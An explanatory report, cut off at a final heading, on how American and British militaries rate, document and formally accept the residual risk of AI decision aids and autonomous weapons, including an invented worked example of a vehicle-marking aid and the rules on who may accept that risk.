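# Oversight, Verification and Accepted Risk in Military AI Systems

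## What does the risk assessment of a military AI system assume?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify objects in images, sort intelligence, suggest targets and plan operations, and some weapons select their own targets. All these systems make mistakes, some of which can kill people nobody meant to attack. So before a military fields one, its engineers and safety staff work out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and how likely it is. They add safeguards, and an official or commander then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The best-documented rules for this process are American and British. Other militaries may follow different processes or may not publish theirs.

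An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition closely follows the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on such weapons. The directive's wording may have changed since, because a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update it within 90 days. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy radar emitters as early as the 1990s, arguably meets the definition.

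An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who decides. One example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the American military uses. A general-purpose model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is one that a company trains for many tasks and customers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Maven reportedly has Claude built into it. The categories overlap because a commercial model can be part of a decision-support system, and that system's output can end up guiding a weapon.

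How an error leads to harm depends on the system. A Harpy that homes in on the wrong emitter has already carried out the attack, whereas a wrong recommendation from a decision aid does harm only if somebody acts on it. For this reason, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticism of one military AI system often does not apply to another. They add that whether a use is permissible can rarely be judged from the system alone, because the context and the limits on use usually matter more.

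The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is operated. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to carry out a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must still make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security's article concludes that the drone could be an autonomous weapon but is reportedly operated as a semi-autonomous one. A risk assessment that assumes the operator's approval applies only as long as the force using the drone requires that approval.

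The rules cover the categories unevenly. Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it leaves out decision support, a gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to close. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves out decision aids that do not physically act, though it refers readers to a companion volume on AI-enabled systems. The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) is broader and applies to all defence projects that include AI. Its cover note says that the document in many ways describes an ideal end state, and that teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

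### Hazards, safeguards and what remains

The vocabulary comes from system safety engineering, which long predates the current interest in AI. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) sets out the American method. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists a September 2023 revision as the current version. According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, programmes must assess the hazards of AI and autonomous weapons within the same process as all other hazards.

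The 2012 text defines a hazard as a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap as an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. Severity is how bad the mishap would be, and likelihood, which the standard calls probability, is how often to expect it. Risk combines the two, and assessors usually look it up in a matrix. In software that labels vehicles for a targeting team, the hazard might be that it labels a civilian truck as military, and the mishap would be a strike on the truck.

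A safeguard, or "mitigation measure", either removes the hazard or makes the mishap less severe or less likely. The standard ranks safeguards by how well they work:

1. a design choice that eliminates the hazard
2. a design change that reduces the risk
3. an engineered feature that interrupts the chain of events
4. a warning device
5. signs, procedures, training and protective equipment

It advises programmes not to rely only on training and procedures where a mishap could fall into either of the two worst severity categories. This is awkward for AI decision support, where the safeguard people mention most is a trained person following a procedure.

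Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place and working. The 2012 standard does not define the term, but its predecessor, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882D System Safety* (2000), required programmes to report "residual mishap risk" to the appropriate authority, who had to accept it. Because residual risk assumes working safeguards, the force runs a larger risk than the one accepted if a safeguard stops working and nobody notices.

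The risk assessment of a weapon also assumes some residual risk. Directive 3000.09 defines minimising failures as reducing "unintended engagements" to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. Unintended engagements are uses of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The directive explicitly states that the aim is not the lowest possible risk, which would require a weapon never to fire.

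Its definition of failure is broad and includes human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as well as malfunctions and coding errors. Under this definition, a working sensor that mistakes a decoy for a tank has failed. Peacetime accident records are of limited help with such failures because an enemy deliberately chooses conditions that are bad for the system.

A system's operating domain, which many documents call its "operational design domain", is the place, weather, sensors, targets and tasks for which developers designed and assessed it. *Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary of JSP 936 by the law firm Burges Salmon, says users must ensure reliable performance within that domain and monitor it continuously. The assessment provides no evidence of whether the system works outside the domain.

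### From requirement to withdrawal

A system starts with requirements, in which a force sets out what the system must do. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back. The Ministry of Defence warns that with machine learning this tracing often fails at the level of detailed requirements, because the system learns its behaviour from data. Developers must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the intent of the original requirements. They must also carry out a hazard analysis that covers the ways data can fail, and report any new hazards to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.

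The Department of Defense wants testers to start work before the requirements are finished and continue after fielding, although testing is formally the next step. One reason is that nobody knows how "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot readily inspect, will perform in untested scenarios. A good test score is evidence about other scenarios only to the extent that they resemble the ones tested.

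MIL-STD-882E requires the appropriate authority to accept known risks before the system exposes people, equipment or the environment to them. The government must also keep a record of the configuration and the documents behind the decision throughout the system's life. Reviewers can use that record years later to ask whether the system in the field is still the one whose risks the authority accepted.

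British rules require each defence organisation to have a responsible AI senior officer. When a system passes from development to operations, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Directive 3000.09 requires American commanders to use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and operator training. While a system is in use, its developers monitor the model's performance and collect new data for the next version. JSP 936 treats this stage as continual validation.

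Modifications come quickly because developers can retrain a model much faster than a shipyard can refit a ship. Under the directive, a modified version of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, intended missions, environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Of these, only the algorithms are part of the software. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference, so the weapon's owners must judge, at least initially, whether their own change requires another review.

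Withdrawal from service gets the least attention. MIL-STD-882E covers a system through disposal, and *Principles into Practice*, a guide that draws on JSP 936, makes decommissioning the last stage of the life cycle, with obsolescence as one of the things to manage. For software, the practical difficulty is that an old version can keep running on somebody's machine after support ends.

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026) divides a typical military purchase into six phases and notes that for AI these phases often run at the same time and repeat. A unit may be using one version while testers examine the next and engineers rewrite the requirements for the version after that. Approval therefore applies to a particular version of the system at a particular date.

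### An assessment is a list of conditions

MIL-STD-882E defines a system to include the personnel, data and services needed to perform a function "within a stated environment", along with the machine. It also ties the risk of testing or fielding a system to a specified configuration of hardware and software. A risk rating therefore assumes that the inputs resemble those in the tests, that the error rates measured there hold, that the software is the same version, that the users have the training and time the assessors expected, and that the safeguards work.

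Any of these conditions can stop holding after approval without anyone breaking a rule. A unit may move to another region, a supplier may issue an update, experienced analysts may rotate out, or the same analysts may get twice as many images to check. The conditions also depend on one another. For example, an error rate measured in clear weather depends on both the model and the weather. For autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 requires the senior reviewers to verify before fielding that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the operational environment, the data inputs and the use of the system.

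### A worked example

The following case is invented, and so are its numbers. A decision aid watches drone video and marks each vehicle it sees as military or civilian. The people who assessed it made these assumptions:

- The video shows desert terrain in daylight.
- The software version is frozen.
- 5% of the vehicles are military. This is the base rate, the share of all observed objects that really are targets.
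- The aid marks 90% of the military vehicles as military. This is its recall.
- It wrongly marks 2% of the civilian vehicles as military. This is its false-positive rate.
- An analyst reviews every vehicle marked as military and catches 90% of the false marks.

Suppose the drone sees 10,000 vehicles. Of these, 500 are military, and the aid marks 450 of them and misses 50. The other 9,500 are civilian, and the aid wrongly marks 190. Of the 640 marked vehicles, 450 are military, so the precision (the share of marked objects that are targets) is about 70%. The analyst catches 171 of the 190 false marks, which leaves 19 civilian vehicles that a targeting team now believes to be military. Other checks may follow before any strike.

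Now the unit moves to a district with less military traffic, where the base rate is 1%. The model, the light and the terrain are the same as before. Of 10,000 vehicles only 100 are military, and the aid marks 90 of them. It also marks 2% of 9,900 civilian vehicles, which is 198. Precision has fallen to 90 out of 288, or about 31%. In general, with recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$,

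$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The developer can measure $r$ and $f$ on test footage, but $b$ depends on where the unit is flying, and work on the model won't change it.

The number of false marks that survive review has barely changed, from 19 in the first district to about 20 in the second. But in the first district the aid found nearly 24 real military vehicles for each civilian one the analyst missed, and in the second it finds between four and five. If a commander accepted the risk because the aid was finding so many targets, that reason no longer holds, even though the number of surviving errors is almost the same.

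Other assumptions fail in other ways. Each row below changes one of them and holds the rest fixed, again for 10,000 vehicles.

| What changes | Marked correctly | Marked wrongly | Precision | False marks after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 450 | 190 | 70% | 19 |
| Base rate falls to 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% | 20 |
| Recall falls to 60% | 300 | 190 | 61% | 19 |
| False-positive rate rises to 4% | 450 | 380 | 54% | 38 |
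| Analyst catches only 50% of false marks | 450 | 190 | 70% | 95 |

The largest rise in surviving errors comes from the analyst. Precision does not reflect this rise because it is calculated from the marks before anyone reviews them. The 90% catch rate is also the assumption that testing the model alone cannot verify.

Test data can hide the base-rate problem. The Ministry of Defence advises that classes of object that are rare in the real world might need to be over-represented in the data so that the model learns to classify them properly. This is sound practice, but it makes precision on the test data a poor guide to precision in the field. If half the vehicles in a test set of 10,000 were military, the same aid would correctly mark 4,500 vehicles as military and wrongly mark 100, a precision of about 98%. That figure would be correct for the test set but badly misleading for a unit working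 where only 1% of vehicles are military.

Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish specifications for suppliers that include acceptable error rates and testing protocols. For the vehicle aid, the specification would need to give the base rate alongside the error rates for the unit to know what precision to expect. Even then, the unit could not tell from the aid's output why the number of marked vehicles had changed. After the move, the aid marks 288 vehicles in every 10,000, down from 640. But the count would also be 288 if the base rate had stayed at 5% and recall had fallen to about 20%. To find out whether there are fewer tanks in the district or the model is missing more of them, somebody has to identify a sample of vehicles independently of the aid, including some that it did not mark.

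## How is the risk of a military AI system rated?

Assessors must rate a risk before an official can accept it, and in the United States the rating helps determine which official that is. American assessors use MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), which predates most military use of machine learning. Green (2023), in *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, noted that the standard had no guidance on AI. He quoted the cover letter of a 2021 draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, which called the existing guidance "woefully lacking".

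MIL-STD-882F, the successor to MIL-STD-882E, has been slow to arrive. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said the Air Force would prepare 882F only if the group recommended a revision and a standards council approved it.

### Severity, probability and the matrix

An assessor first puts the mishap that a hazard could cause into one of four severity categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability, irreversible significant damage to the environment or a loss of at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss at least one day of work or cost at least $100,000. Anything less severe is Negligible.

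The assessor then estimates how likely the mishap is. The standard prefers measured frequencies where representative data exist. Otherwise the assessor picks the verbal description that fits best. Programmes may use their own numerical definitions but must document them, and "Improbable" generally means less than one in a million. The two judgements together give the risk level:

| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
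|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely, but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: so unlikely that it may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that no longer exist, and a programme cannot reach it through training, doctrine or warnings. A hazard that could kill therefore stays at Medium or above until designers remove it. The severity columns are coarse: Catastrophic covers a strike on one driver, a strike on a full bus and the loss of an empty $10 million drone.

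Assessors rate the same hazard more than once. The initial rating is a fixed baseline, and the target rating is the level the programme manager hopes to reach with safeguards. Further ratings cover particular events, such as a test or fielding. If mishap reports or user feedback show that the risk is higher or lower than people thought, the programme has to rate it again and get the new rating accepted.

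### Software: control instead of probability

The matrix works tolerably for a pump or a fuse, because engineers can count how often pumps and fuses fail. The Department of Defense holds that nobody can do this for a single software function, which is usually specific to one application and has no useful failure history. For software, then, the standard replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has over hardware or decisions. Combining that with severity gives a "software criticality index" from 1 (most critical) to 5:

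| Degree of control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: controls hardware, with no possibility of safe detection and intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: controls hardware, or shows information needing an immediate response, with time to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: needs someone or something else to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
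| 4. Influential: informs decisions, but the operator need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do, which the standard calls the "level of rigour". At index 5 they have nothing further to do. At index 4 they run tests aimed specifically at safety. At index 3 those tests must be in-depth, and the developers also analyse the requirements and the architecture. Index 2 adds analysis of the design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code.

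A companion guide, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), breaks this work into steps. Engineers trace each safety requirement to the hazard behind it, the design and the implementation. For the most critical software, they choose which functions and modules to examine, set objectives and then analyse the code. A programme can tailor the list of tasks if both the buyer and the developer approve.

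A programme can continue without completing the work. If the tasks for index 1 are incomplete, the software's contribution to risk is recorded as High, and the programme manager either pays for the missing work or prepares a formal case for accepting a High risk. The default is Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4.

Machine learning makes that default hard to avoid. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) examined the tasks required at index 1. One usual technique is to check that the tests have exercised every condition in the program's decisions and shown that each can change the outcome. But a neural network's code is mostly generic arithmetic, and its behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, so a tester could exercise every line without learning how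 the network handles trucks. Testing all possible inputs instead would take too long even for small systems. Nagy and Sivapragasam concluded that completing all the tasks would likely be impossible for an AI function that could cause a catastrophic mishap.

They advise making the AI function less important, either by limiting the harm it can do or by giving it less control. For catastrophic hazards, they regard category 3 as the safest an AI function can reach. They admit that this is harder with AI, because the AI is often the only part of the system that processes the data. Miller and Nagy argue more bluntly in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety* that code review of AI functions is impractical, so avoiding it means reducing their autonomy.

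There is an odd reversal here. With conventional software, engineers can read the code but struggle to estimate how often it will fail. With the vehicle-marking aid they can learn little from the code, but they can count its errors on labelled video. The standard's reason for giving up on probability is weaker for machine learning than for the software its drafters had in mind, and the substitute, close study of how the program works, is weaker too. (Counting errors has limits of its own, which depend on the size and realism of the test.)

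### The vehicle aid, rated twice

In the earlier invented example, the aid wrongly marks 190 civilian vehicles as military out of 10,000 vehicles checked, and the analyst misses 19 of those errors. The mishap is a strike that kills people in a civilian truck, so its severity is Catastrophic however the unit uses the aid.

Suppose first that the analyst decides which marks to pass on. Over its service life, one aid sees 10,000 vehicles, and 19 false marks survive review. One in a thousand of those marks ends in a strike, because the force never attacks most vehicles on the list and later checks catch other errors. The expected number of wrong strikes is 19 × 0.001 = 0.019, or about a 2% chance over the aid's life. This fits the description "Unlikely, but possible", so the probability is Remote and the risk is Serious.

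If the same software is installed on a weapon that attacks every vehicle the software marks, all 190 false marks become strikes. The probability is then Frequent and the risk is High.

The expected number of wrong strikes has risen ten-thousandfold, but the rating has moved by only one step. Even that step depends on whether the assessor rates a single system or a whole fleet. The standard has a second set of descriptions for fleets, and a force with 500 of the supervised aids should expect nine or ten wrong strikes. That matches the fleet description of Occasional, "will occur several times", which makes the risk High, the same rating as the unsupervised weapon.

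The software index depends just as much on judgement. On the weapon, the software falls in category 1 and gets index 1. With people deciding, it could go in category 3 and get index 2, if the analyst and the later checks count as several independent safeguards. An assessor might doubt that they do if the analyst sees only the same video with the aid's mark already on it. The software would then arguably belong in category 2, which also gives index 1. Category 4 does not fit, even if the tool only gives advice, because it covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard uses only for Marginal and Negligible harm.

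The analyst's presence can change the required level of rigour by one, but the analyst's skill matters much less. If the catch rate fell from 90% to 50%, 95 false marks would survive instead of 19. The chance of a wrong strike over one aid's life would rise to about 9%, but an assessor could still call that Remote, and the index would not change. The Department of Defense, in its 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems, describes the human operator as an independent layer of safety and warns that removing the operator shifts responsibility to designers, developers and testers. The index does not measure how effective that layer is.

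### The British test: reasonable practicability and the safety case

British safety engineers apply the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, which grew out of workplace safety law. It requires the people responsible for a risk to keep reducing it until the cost, time and trouble of the next safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe the three bands of risk used with ALARP: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The principle matters most in the middle band, where a risk is tolerable only if nobody can reasonably reduce it further.

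Like ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), MIL-STD-882E says programmes should reduce risk to the lowest acceptable level, but "within the constraints of cost, schedule, and performance". The budget is therefore a constraint from the start, whereas under ALARP a team can cite cost as a reason not to reduce a risk only when that cost is far out of proportion to the harm avoided.

Suppose a second analyst checking the vehicle aid's marks would catch half of the false ones that the first analyst misses. The expected number of wrong strikes per aid would fall from 0.019 to 0.0095, but the rating on the American matrix would stay at Serious. Across 500 aids, the second analyst would prevent nearly five wrong strikes. Under ALARP, the team would have to add the analyst or show that the expense was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Showing that requires some view of what the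 lives saved are worth, which is the hard part of the test.

Such reasoning usually appears in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the common "claims, arguments and evidence" layout, the author states a top-level claim, splits it into smaller claims, explains why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and attaches evidence to each. The approach was once particular to Britain, but the American guidebook now recommends it too, under the name "assurance case".

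For machine-learning components the guidebook points to AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Its six stages each produce part of the argument. For the vehicle aid they might run like this:

1. **Scope.** The team describes the aid's role and operating domain, and takes over the safety requirements that the wider system places on it. Here the domain is daytime video of desert terrain, with an analyst reviewing every mark.
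2. **Requirements.** "Do not cause strikes on civilians" becomes something a model can pass or fail, such as a false-positive rate of no more than 2%, including when vehicles are dusty or half hidden.
3. **Data.** The team shows that the footage is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and keeps some of it back for verification.
4. **Learning.** Developers record how they chose and trained the model and how it did on their own tests.
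5. **Verification.** The team tests the finished model on the footage that the developers never used.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers show that the model still meets its requirements inside the real system, with real cameras, and that the system copes when the model is wrong.

The top claim might be that the aid contributes no more than an acceptable risk of wrong strikes when used by day over desert. A measured false-positive rate supports only one branch of that claim. A second branch needs evidence that the footage resembles what the drones will record, and a third needs evidence that analysts catch 90% of false marks. AMLAS covers the learned component, so most of the evidence about analysts must come from the safety case for the whole system.

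A missing piece is easier to spot in this layout than in a matrix cell. If the unit moves to a wooded district, a reviewer can find the claim about terrain and see that the evidence no longer supports it. But a well-organised case can look convincing even when its evidence is weak. The guidebook warns that cases also take a lot of time, become intricate for complex systems and leave open how to calculate overall confidence from a mixture of test results and expert judgement.

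### Uncertainty and unfinished knowledge

A cell in a risk matrix looks the same whether the estimate behind it comes from ten thousand trials or from a guess. Blanchard and colleagues add that different assessors can choose different levels for comparable weapons. The vehicle aid, for example, could be rated Serious or High without any arithmetic error. They also say that developers and operators may stop taking ratings seriously if the ratings look arbitrary.

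One fix is to replace the boxes with continuous scales and draw bands of uncertainty on them. Another is to grade the knowledge behind each probability as strong, medium or weak, an approach Blanchard and colleagues take from the risk researcher Terje Aven. They give the example of two hazards, mistaken targeting with a probability below 0.2 and an adversarial attack with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. If the first estimate is based on weak knowledge and the second on strong knowledge, the two hazards could deserve the same rating.

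In the illustrative matrix, moving from the lowest probability band to the next raises the risk of "serious" harm from negligible to high. The rating therefore depends heavily on where the designer sets the bands. A 19% chance of serious harm would count as negligible in this matrix, whereas under MIL-STD-882E even a one-in-a-million chance of a death is Medium. Grading the knowledge behind a probability estimate helps to show when it is a guess, but it doesn't help much if the bands are too wide.

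### Does rigorous work mean few errors?

Developers can complete every required task and still have a system that makes too many mistakes. MIL-STD-882E states that the software matrix is not an assessment of risk, and that the tasks increase confidence that the software will perform as specified. The vehicle aid can mark 190 civilian vehicles as military and still perform as specified, because its specification allows a 2% error rate.

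The argument for rigour is that it finds faults that a test may never trigger, such as mislabelled training images or a class of vehicle missing from the data. Green describes one attempt to adapt the idea to AI, Nagy's set of fourteen tasks, which covers requirements, architecture, algorithm design, code and testing, with questions for developers to answer at each stage. This is better than relying on code review, which cannot explain an AI system. The tasks still don't produce an error rate, so an assessor also needs the measured rate.

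Some harm involves no failure at all, which is one reason why Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, judged current Army safety requirements to be likely ill-adapted to AI. She recommends supplementing them with system-theoretic process analysis, in which a team works out who and what controls a process and asks how each action could be unsafe in context. There are four ways, and the vehicle aid has an example of each:

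- It fails to mark a military truck that is approaching a friendly patrol.
- It marks a civilian truck.
- It marks a military truck too late, after the truck has entered a market.
- It keeps a mark on the map too long, after the truck has left and a taxi has parked in its place.

In the last two cases the aid classified the truck correctly, so they would not affect its false-positive rate. Mutuel reports that her office found missing interfaces and produced new test cases when it applied the method to future Army aircraft. She calls the method an avenue rather than a complete solution because it identifies dangerous situations but doesn't estimate how often they will arise.

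### Civilians in a scheme built for accidents

MIL-STD-882E defines a mishap as something unintentional. An explosion in an ammunition magazine clearly fits this definition. A strike on a civilian truck that everyone believed was military also fits, though less obviously, because the team meant to fire but did not mean to kill that driver. Deaths that a commander foresees and accepts in order to hit a real target fit badly, because the system worked as designed and the people did what they intended. Those deaths are mainly a matter for the law of war and the rules of engagement, but a change in the aid's error rate or the weapon's blast can raise or lower their number.

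Under the 2012 text, assessors must consider effects on "the public", which does not exclude foreign civilians. But its foreword refers to protecting American defence personnel, systems and property, along with the environment. The September 2023 revision, known as Change 1, partly corrected this. According to *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* (Hales, 2023), it added the risk of civilian harm to the foreword, defined the term and listed civilian-harm requirements among those that programmes should identify. Under the Pentagon plan behind the change, safety reviews were to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch or adjust its explosive yield.

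These useful features belong near the top of the standard's ranking of safeguards because they are part of the design. However, Hales's list of changes does not include the definition of a mishap, the severity categories or the matrix. A programme now has a clearer duty to look for ways to protect civilians, but it still has no better scale for recording how many it expects to harm.

Mutuel's method starts at an earlier step, by identifying the stakeholders and what each could lose. Her example analysis lists non-combatants as stakeholders, alongside commanders, aircrew and maintenance staff, but excludes hostile actors. The analysis therefore includes civilians before anyone has decided whether their deaths would be accidents.

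### Rating predictability together with consequence

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree and that judging it alone makes little sense. A highly unpredictable component with negligible effects might be acceptable under certain conditions. They would rate a weapon by the hazard it poses, who and what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what safeguards exist. A large payload or a nearby town can therefore make the same degree of unpredictability much more dangerous.

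They then compare the harm with the reason for running the risk, using a formula from the legal theorist Robert Alexy:

$$W_{x,y} = \frac{I_x \cdot W_x}{C_y \cdot W_y}$$

Here $I_x$ is how far the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and $C_y$ is how important the competing military interest is in the particular case. $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the weights people give the principle and the military interest in general. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours using the weapon. Blanchard and colleagues decline to supply numbers because states have not agreed on any and the choice could look arbitrary. The formula makes it easier to see where governments disagree, but those with different weights will still reach different answers.

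Shanahan, in *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, avoids arithmetic altogether. A retired American general who led Project Maven, the Pentagon's early effort to use AI on intelligence data, he proposes five levels:

| Level | Type of system | Example or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons with excessive risk | AI replacing human judgement on a nuclear launch |
| 2 | High-risk permitted weapons | The most stringent safeguards |
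| 3 | Medium-risk permitted weapons | Normally includes purely defensive autonomous systems |
| 4 | Critical decision support | AI that plans attack options |
| 5 | Non-critical decision support | Personnel or finance software |

Assessors would rate a weapon's risk by its predictability, reliability, lethality, autonomy, destructive potential and the reversibility of its effects. This method includes factors that MIL-STD-882E leaves assessors to think of themselves, and a commander could understand it in a few minutes.

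The rating is weakest at the boundary between weapons and decision support. When an analyst checks its marks, the vehicle aid is rated level 4, where Shanahan says tolerance for risk might be higher than for weapons. On a weapon that fires by itself, it is rated level 2 or 3, or level 1 if the risk is excessive. This difference is reasonable if the analyst stops most wrong marks. If the analyst approves nearly everything, the aid endangers the same civilian trucks at level 4 but is held to a more relaxed standard.

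## Who may accept the risk that remains?

An American programme manager can accept some safety risks alone but must take the larger ones to more senior officials. MIL-STD-882E, the standard that supplies the risk matrix, leaves the exact levels to the Pentagon's acquisition rules. Those rules have long tied them to the rating:

| Risk level | Who accepts it | Must the user formally agree? |
|---|---|---|
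| High | The component acquisition executive, the top buying official of a service or agency | Yes |
| Serious | A programme executive officer, who runs a group of related programmes | Yes |
| Medium or Low | The programme manager | No |

The "user" here is a command or agency that represents the people who will operate the system or work near it. Its representative must be at the same level as the official accepting the risk, so an acquisition chief cannot rely on a junior officer's agreement.

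The second signature is useful because buyers and users know different things. In the invented example of the vehicle-marking aid, the programme office knows how the software performed in tests. The user knows whether the unit will have a trained analyst for every video feed, and the estimate of 19 surviving false marks depends on that analyst. A user who expects to be short of analysts has a good reason to refuse to sign. The civilian truck drivers bear most of the risk in this example, and nobody in the procedure represents them.

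Under the table, rating a fleet instead of a single system can also change who may accept the risk. A single supervised aid was rated Serious, so a programme executive officer could accept its risk. The fleet of 500 was rated High, so the decision went to the top acquisition official, even though the software and error rate were the same. A hazard that could kill someone but is "Improbable" counts as Medium, and a programme manager can accept it without the user's formal agreement.

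### Senior review of autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons need approvals beyond the safety ones. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third approver is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. Any of the three can stop the weapon by withholding approval.

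The reviewers work through a list of things to verify, which changes between the two stages:

| Matter | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over the use of force | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that the system, doctrine and training allow it |
| Failures | The design minimises their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards and a monitoring regime are in place |
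| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Time and area of an attack | The design keeps to the commander's intentions, or stops or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to people and things that are not targets | The design and the planned way of using it account for this | No separate item |
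| Law | A preliminary legal review | A completed legal review |

Risk to non-targets is therefore an explicit item only at the first review, when the reviewers have the least evidence about it. The second review addresses it indirectly, because the tests must be in proportion to the possible consequences of an unintended engagement.

Neither list contains a number. The directive makes one under secretary responsible for overseeing research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but it sets no such threshold itself. It also does not define the "appropriate" level of human judgement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 American government paper that describes "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility makes sense for a rule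 that has to cover both torpedoes and drone swarms, but it also means that an outsider could not tell whether the reviewers had held two weapons to the same standard.

The Congressional Research Service stresses that American policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the American military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Both can be right if no such weapon has yet passed the review. Senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed one.

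### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, as long as they have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend an occupied base, vehicle or ship against sudden or overwhelming attack, and that select objects rather than people
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by selecting objects
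- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects, for instance by disabling their electronics

These weapons still need testing and the ordinary acquisition approvals. The Department of Defense also wants the reason a weapon qualifies for the exemption recorded before formal development and again before fielding.

The case for the second exemption is clear because a crew under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and few civilian objects look like an incoming missile. An air-defence system can still mistake a friendly aircraft for one, however. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to apply because it depends on what counts as a specific target group, which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank.

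Just Security describes a borderline case. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the formation has scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the swarm may now search the area for individual tanks, it does much of the target selection itself. The directive does not settle whether such a swarm is still semi-autonomous. If the programme classifies it as semi-autonomous, the three senior officials never review it.

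The other way to avoid the senior review is a waiver, which any of the under secretaries involved, or the vice chairman, may request from the deputy secretary of defence in "cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. But a waiver removes only the senior review. The services must still test the weapon and have lawyers examine it, because other parts of the directive require both.

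The Congressional Research Service reports that the 2026 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. An earlier act requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. According to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, the 2026 act added legal reviews to that requirement. Notification lets legislators ask questions about a waiver but doesn't give them the power to veto it.

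### What is left to the commander
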